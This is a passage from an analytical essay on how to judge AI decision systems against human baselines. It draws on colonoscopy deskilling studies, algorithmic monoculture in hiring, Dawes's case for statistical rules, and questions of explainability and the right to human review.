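Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The software therefore looks helpful or harmful depending on the baseline. Detection with the software was 2.9 points higher than on days when it was off, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before anyone used it. Either of these two differences could be due to chance.

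If the fall is real, it affects many earlier trials. A pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials found that such software raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, but Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the gain arose because doctors in the control groups had grown used to the software and detected less without it. Randomizing patients doesn't prevent this, because the same doctors treat both groups.

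The Polish study has serious weaknesses. It compared the same doctors at two different times, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, though more of them were men, which raises it. The fall in detection persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for whether doctors were hurried. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were found about as often as before. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating.

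### What later studies found

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Two other studies of colonoscopy found no decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

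| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was that inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. After the software was removed, their results were almost the same as before they had it, adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors did a little over 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase, so a real fall of five points could have gone undetected about a quarter of the time.

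The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without the software, sometimes from one day to the next, while the Norwegians had it taken away altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone.

A Japanese hospital put polyp-detection software in half its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, matched 4,712 patients and found that adenoma detection in the rooms without the software did not decline over three years. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors working without the software found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The software may have drawn doctors' attention to trivial growths,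 and the patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed in ways the matching missed. If the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure for these studies, because software can raise it by finding growths that matter little.

### When few people still work unaided

The Polish figures give three possible baselines, each suited to a different decision. A clinic deciding whether to switch the software off should compare it with its current doctors working unaided, who find adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies. To judge whether buying the software was a good idea, the clinic needs the 28.4% detection rate from before the software arrived. A new version has to improve on 25.3%, the rate doctors achieve with the old one. Software that weakens its users' skills becomes harder to remove, because their unaided performance keeps getting worse.

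We still have the 28.4% baseline only because someone recorded it. An organization that has already adopted a machine can keep a control group, rely on a historical rate or require its staff to keep practicing.

A control group needs people who are willing to work without the machine. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, found them hard to keep. In its first experiment, in early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks programmers would do with AI, and those tasks took 19% longer than the rest. In a second experiment, described in METR (2026), the programmers who returned took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were uncertain. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an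 hour probably made recruitment harder too. METR thinks its results understate the benefit of AI because the people and tasks it would have helped most were missing from the experiment.

Assigning whole clinics to work without AI would avoid the problem seen in Poland, where doctors alternated between working with and without it. Some people would object if the software was clearly better, and good doctors might leave for clinics that had it.

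Using a fixed historical rate as the baseline requires no volunteers. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a national study presented in 2026 compared matched patients from before and after AI entered colonoscopy. The share of patients with cancers that appeared six to 36 months after the procedure fell from 0.21% to 0.11%. This is a better outcome measure than a count of polyps, but a comparison between periods also includes the effects of every other improvement in equipment and training.

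A change in the mix of patients can also change the detection rate. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients dropped from half to 40%, the overall rate would fall from 25.2% to 23.1% even if the doctors were as good as before. A hospital therefore needs to save its old results by type of patient, not just as one average. Mori and colleagues recommend measuring detection before, during and after a hospital introduces AI. They also suggest that the hospital might need a period without AI to measure what the doctors can do alone.

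In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the software off. They want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. They think it's fine for doctors to practice some tasks less, provided they can still take over when the software fails or misleads them.

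If the software adds 2.9 percentage points to detection, a hospital that did 1,000 of its 10,000 colonoscopies without it for practice would find adenomas in 29 fewer patients. Such practice may also do little to preserve skill. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it, yet their unaided detection fell. If the software caused that fall, an occasional day without it probably won't preserve their skill, and a longer break might work better. Even a hospital that never plans to give up the software has a reason to find out what works, because patients depend on the doctors' unaided skill when it breaks down.

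## Is a lower average error rate enough?

When a hospital makes its doctors work without software that helps them find growths, to keep up their skills, some of that day's patients get worse care. The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that professionals wrong the people they serve when they set aside a more accurate method. His argument is the strongest case for simply choosing whatever has the lowest average error rate.

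### The duty to use the better rule

Dawes once overheard a young woman at a fair complain that it was "horribly unfair" for a psychology department to reject her on her numbers, without an interview. In his 1979 paper he answered that an interview wouldn't have told the department what she was like. He thought it conceited and unethical for professors to believe they could do better with a half-hour interview or ten minutes with a file than with grades that sum up three and a half years of work. He wrote that using a worse method because the better one feels cold is "cheating the people we serve".

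His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Professionals owe the people they judge the most accurate prediction available.
2. For a particular decision, a tested rule predicts more accurately than the professional does.
3. The professional has no evidence that adjusting the rule case by case would improve it.
4. So a professional who ignores or adjusts the rule gives people less than the profession owes them.

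Someone might doubt the first premise, since we don't usually think a doctor has to be the best available. In *The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work* (2005), Dawes offered a weaker version, that professionals shouldn't attempt what they can't do. A surgeon needn't be the best in the country, but she shouldn't offer operations without evidence that she can perform them. On this version, a psychologist who claims to do better than a rule based only on self-confidence acts unethically. Dawes accepted changes to a rule if someone tested them as carefully as the rule itself. Otherwise, he wrote in *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules* (2002), professionals should use the rule while "totally absenting themselves from the prediction".

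The third premise rules out many acts of kindness. Suppose a department has ten places and gives one to a low-scoring applicant with a special talent. It then has to reject someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

In the agency example, staff who refused to use the machine would cause 1,500 more harmful errors a year, and the people harmed would have a fair complaint. But the first premise is only that professionals owe people accuracy. It doesn't follow that they owe nothing else, or that the average error rate measures the accuracy each person gets.

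### Who bears the errors

A lower total can hide a rise for one group. Suppose the agency's 100,000 decisions concern two groups of people.

| | Decisions | Staff errors | Machine errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90,000 | 4,500 (5%) | 2,700 (3%) |
| Smaller group | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 800 (8%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,500 |

The machine makes 30% fewer errors than the staff overall but 60% more in the smaller group. Dawes's own premise is a reason not to use it for that group, because the staff predict more accurately for those people. If the agency used the machine for the larger group and its staff for the smaller one, it would make 3,200 errors, fewer than with either alone. The law may forbid sorting people that way, for instance if the groups are defined by race. The agency could then ask for a better machine or sort by type of case.

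Whether such a gap is found depends on how finely the data are divided. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Its software scored applicants on how they played online games. Overall, it recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators generally start to worry when the ratio falls below 0.8. But when the researchers examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 in about 11% of positions, by a margin that chance probably can't explain. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. If the software had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the group it recommended most often, 11,513 more of their applications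 would have passed the screening.

These gaps in recommendations aren't necessarily errors, because nobody recorded who would have done the jobs well. The data also have no human baseline. The closest substitute is an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That 7% isn't comparable with the 11%, because Kline's invented applicants were equally qualified by design and the real ones may not have been.

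A ban on any rise in errors for any group would go too far. With enough groups, some will do worse by chance. And if the only way to protect the smaller group were to have staff keep deciding every case, the larger group would face 1,800 more errors so that the smaller one could avoid 300. Fairness can also conflict with safety. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, cite a study of bail which found that meeting common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety, whether a person or an algorithm applies the rule.

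The objection adds a constraint to the baseline. An evaluator should name the groups in advance, compare the machine's error rate for each group with the rate that group faces now, and require a good reason for any increase. The same check would catch the larger errors that automated valuations make in majority-Black neighborhoods. Britain's draft safety principles for driverless cars include a principle on the risk to particular groups of road users.

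### One fault in every case

Ten employees will rarely make the same mistake in the same month. Suppose a faulty update raises the machine's error rate from 3.5% to 20% for a month before anyone notices. That month's 8,333 decisions would include 1,375 extra errors, which would cancel nearly all of the machine's advantage for the year. The same increase in one employee's error rate would cause about 138 extra errors.

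The Boeing 737 MAX shows what a shared fault can do. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe how its automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor that measured the plane's angle. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. Other 737 MAX planes had the same design, and a second one crashed less than five months later after a similar failure.

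On the other hand, one fault is easier to find and fix than ten people's separate bad habits. If the agency checked 100 random decisions a week, a jump from about 3.5 errors to about 20 would be obvious at once, and a fault that lasted a week would cause about 320 extra errors instead of 1,375. This again calls for a constraint, here regular checks and a way to switch the machine off. Switching it off only helps if someone can still do the work.

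### The same applicant refused everywhere

Errors can also fall repeatedly on one person. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, whose job applications kept failing. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or similar ones.

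A shared algorithm can make a market worse even while it lowers each employer's error rate. Suppose two employers each overlook an excellent applicant 20% of the time, independently. Both will overlook her 4% of the time. If they switch to a shared algorithm that overlooks her only 10% of the time, each employer halves its error rate, but both now overlook her 10% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that, however accurate two firms' own methods are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that each firm would prefer to use but that leaves the two with worse hires on average. So if every employer followed Dawes's advice, they could all end up worse off.

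*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that outcomes become more alike whenever systems share components, even if the algorithms differ. Pymetrics used more than 500 models, but it kept applicants' game results for 330 days and used them in every model that assessed those applicants during that time. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. If ten employers had decided independently and each rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, about one person in 6,000 would have failed at all ten. That comparison is rough, because people who apply ten times may choose harder jobs. But Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and still found significantly more people failing everywhere than chance would produce. In Kline's experiment, where firms probably used a mixture of methods, chance explained the pattern well.

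Because the software gives the same answer every time, Bommasani and colleagues could also test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But an applicant who tried a realistic range of jobs would need about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of one recommendation, compared with ten if the models were independent. A recommendation also only gets the application in front of a person. Language models may spread the problem, since *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a study in which every model tested rejected some of the same applicants.

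The software may still have been right about these people. Ten good recruiters would also agree to reject someone who couldn't do the job, so independent decisions are a demanding baseline.

Hedden and Raghavan's stronger reply is that employers have a fixed number of jobs, so a shared algorithm changes who is left without one, but not how many. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person, and we know nothing about how the algorithms rank people. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate comes last in two of them. Two separate algorithms have 36 possible pairs of rankings, and the same candidate gets no job in 12, so the chance is a third either way. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a model in which sharing an algorithm could even make applicants better off on average, and firms worse off, plausibly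 because any applicant the algorithm accepts gets several offers and can pick a favorite.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarizes the view of Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high. Hedden and Raghavan reject this view but take the point about worse hires more seriously. They suggest combining many algorithms into one to keep the benefit of different opinions, though they aren't sure this is practical.

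Their argument from fixed numbers works less well for loans. A bank doesn't have a set number of loans to hand out, so if every bank rejects a reliable borrower because of the same faulty score, nobody else necessarily gets the money. Shared errors then increase the number of people shut out.

Answering this objection requires a different baseline. An employer that compares the software with its own recruiters will never see the problem, because the harm comes from what other employers do. A fair comparison sets everything an applicant faces across the market now against what they would face if most employers used the same few vendors.

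### Strange errors and worst cases

Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors. He knew of no judge who had outperformed it. The staff could easily see the formula's mistakes because they wouldn't have made them, but they were much less likely to notice the mistakes of their own that it would have prevented.

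The philosopher Scott Hill offers the best defense of the hospital, although he was writing about AI. *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* argues that people's hidden thought processes are stable, much the same from person to person, and safe in the sense that they won't lead anyone to do something utterly alien. Developers build AI systems from different data and for different goals, and the systems change fast. A short test can therefore be enough for a person but not for a machine. An examiner can pass a learner driver in under an hour because we already know a great deal about people, including that someone who stops for a child in a red coat will stop for one in a blue coat, which an examiner would have to check in a machine.

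Hill's contrast is weaker if a machine stays the same. All copies of one version work the same way, so what testers learn about one copy holds for the others, which isn't true of people. Testers lose that advantage each time the vendor changes the software.

A related worry is that an average reveals little about rare disasters. *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), a blog post, notes that the United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, so if drivers make 100 decisions a mile, only one decision in ten billion ends in a death. The post stressed how hard this would be for AI to match. Driverless taxis have since had a far better record on injury crashes than human drivers. One commenter replied that the mean is still what matters, which is right if it counts disasters at their full weight, but such a mean is hard to estimate.

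If something hasn't happened in n cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Suppose the agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and a disaster is as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors. If the machine gets through a trial of 100,000 decisions without a disaster, it might still cause up to about three a year, equivalent to 3,000 ordinary errors. If the staff have made 500,000 decisions over five years without a disaster, the same rule gives them an upper limit of about 0.6 a year, equivalent to 600 ordinary errors.

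| | Ordinary errors a year | Possible disasters, in ordinary errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5,000 | 0 to 600 | 5,000 to 5,600 |
| Machine | 3,500 | 0 to 3,000 | 3,500 to 6,500 |

The machine may well be better, but the trial can't show it. The agency could keep the human baseline and deal with the limited evidence by requiring a longer record, introducing the machine in stages, or leaving to its staff the kinds of cases where a disaster is possible.

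### More decisions

If the agency used its machine for 300,000 decisions a year at the same 3.5% error rate, it would make 10,500 harmful errors, more than twice as many as the staff make now. The total would exceed 5,000 at any volume above about 143,000 decisions.

Dawes's argument is about how the agency should judge the people it was going to judge anyway, and each of them does face a lower risk. It doesn't settle whether the agency should judge 200,000 more people.

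That depends on what used to happen to those people. Suppose they were waiting for a benefit because nobody had time to read their applications. The expansion adds 5,500 errors to the yearly total, which is 2.75% of 200,000, so it reduces harm overall if waiting harmed more than 2.75% of them as much as an error would. If the new decisions are instead fraud investigations of people whom nobody would otherwise have suspected, all 7,000 errors among them are new harm, and the agency would need to show what it gained.

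Hiring is closer to the first case. The pymetrics positions drew 2,404 applications each on average, and Bommasani and colleagues think people couldn't feasibly review them all. For many applicants, the realistic alternative to the software is that nobody reads their application. Driving could fit either case. Another commenter on the 2022 post suggested that cheap robotaxis might replace drunk and tired drivers, which would make the extra robotaxi miles a benefit, but robotaxis could also replace train trips.

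The baseline therefore has to cover everyone the machine will affect, not just the people staff now judge. Without the machine, the others may face a delay, a default outcome or nothing at all, and someone has to estimate how much harm that does.

### The double standard

People also want to know why a decision went against them. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that no AI system that substantially affects someone's life should be deployed unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in areas such as law and medicine, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy".

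Zerilli and colleagues call it a double standard to demand to see a machine's inner workings, because people can't meet that demand either. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant in the first few seconds and honestly believe afterwards that the decision was about income. We accept the reasons people give because they are useful, even though nobody can check them against what went on in the person's head. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind a good official would give, naming the few facts that mattered most. Insisting on seeing a machine's inner workings could keep accurate systems out of the areas that would gain most from them.

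An agency can measure how many harmful errors it would add by requiring an explainable machine. Suppose the explainable version has an error rate of 3.7%. Requiring it would mean 200 more harmful errors a year than the opaque version makes, but 1,300 fewer than the staff make. If the best explainable version had an error rate of 5.5%, the agency would do better to keep its staff, and the requirement would in effect add 1,500 errors a year compared with using the opaque version.

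Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments for asking more of machines than of people. The first uses the 737 MAX. We could explain a crash the way we usually explain human actions, by saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down. That explanation doesn't help engineers prevent the next crash, because they need to know that the design depended on one sensor. The second argument is that we are more responsible for what a machine does because we can often look inside it and change its design, which we can't do with a brain.

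They also argue that some systems have no reasons that anyone could put into words. A program that recognizes dogs might rely on an arithmetical combination of the colors of a few pixels. A simpler explanation in plain English might not match what the program does. In a footnote they add that prying into a machine might be justified when prying into a judge's mind is not, because people have a right to privacy.

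The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. A rejected applicant needs to know which facts counted so that she can challenge any that are wrong, and a short reason is enough if it is true. An investigator needs to see the system's design. Letting inspectors see it usually doesn't reduce accuracy, so there is little objection to a double standard for investigators. In the later paper *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli himself considers when people need deeper explanations than the everyday kind.

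Simple formulas avoid most of the dispute. When Dawes proposed a points system for dividing cuts to fellowships at the University of Oregon, someone told him that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee realized it couldn't defend cuts based on intuition and adopted such a system, with points that anyone could read and argue with.

The question is hardest when a machine is accurate but can't give a true reason for its decisions. Researchers whose work the British Psychological Society reports think that holding such machines to a higher standard than less accurate people might harm social welfare. The society adds that someone first has to show that the machine is more accurate. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* doubts that automated systems can supply what people want from an explanation and recommends judging them by their outcomes instead. That suits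 an auditor, but an applicant whom the machine has wrongly rejected needs a way to contest the decision, and a low average error rate doesn't give her one. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that openness about an algorithm's inner workings isn't the best way to provide it.

This part of the objection adds constraints that should apply to both staff and machines. Every decision should come with a true reason where one exists, a record that an investigator can use, and the name of an official who can reverse it.

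### When prediction is the wrong task

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan raise a more basic objection to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict what a person will do and then decide what happens to them based on that prediction. These include the risk scores that courts use before trial. They argue that such systems tend to fail by their own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that developers should have to justify them. Recht quotes their view that trying to predict which defendants are risky neither explains the behavior nor helps anyone find better ways to intervene.

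Suppose 20 of 100 released defendants will miss court, 12 of them because they will forget the date. If a model identified exactly those 20, a judge could jail them and nobody would miss court. A text message the day before might bring the 12 back, leaving eight missed dates and nobody in jail. Comparing the model's predictions with the judge's would not reveal the option of sending reminders.

The complaint about deciding by prediction applies to judges too, since a judge who guesses who will run away is also making a prediction, and probably a worse one. Where something like a court-date reminder would work, the baseline should change, because the best achievable human process may need no prediction at all. But if it would be wrong to jail someone for what they might do, comparing error rates is irrelevant.

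### The right to a human decision

European law gives people some protection from automated decisions, however accurate those decisions are. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, people have a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Where the law allows such decisions, they can ask for a person to step in, give their own point of view and challenge the result. The right to an explanation of a particular decision appears in a non-binding introductory passage.

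Human review can raise or lower the number of errors, depending on who asks for it. Suppose 10,000 of the agency's 100,000 people ask for review. If they were a random sample and the staff decided their cases afresh, the staff would make 500 errors where the machine made 350. But people usually ask because they think something has gone wrong, and they often know a fact that the machine didn't have. Suppose half of the machine's 3,500 errors are among these 10,000 cases. If reviewers correct 80% of those 1,750 errors and wrongly overturn 5% of the 8,250 correct decisions, they remove 1,400 errors and add about 410. The total falls from 3,500 to about 2,500, fewer than the two-person process would make. In that case, people who defend automation for its accuracy should also support a right to human review.

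Some people would want a person to decide even if it made errors more likely. Dawes would answer that meeting face to face doesn't guarantee fair treatment, and he noted that some of the worst doctors spend a lot of time talking with their patients. But someone can understand the numbers and still prefer a 5% chance of error from a person who has to listen to a 3.5% chance from a machine. An agency could let applicants choose, as long as an error would harm only the person who chose. A defendant can't accept a higher risk on behalf of the people he might hurt, and a passenger can't accept one on behalf of pedestrians.
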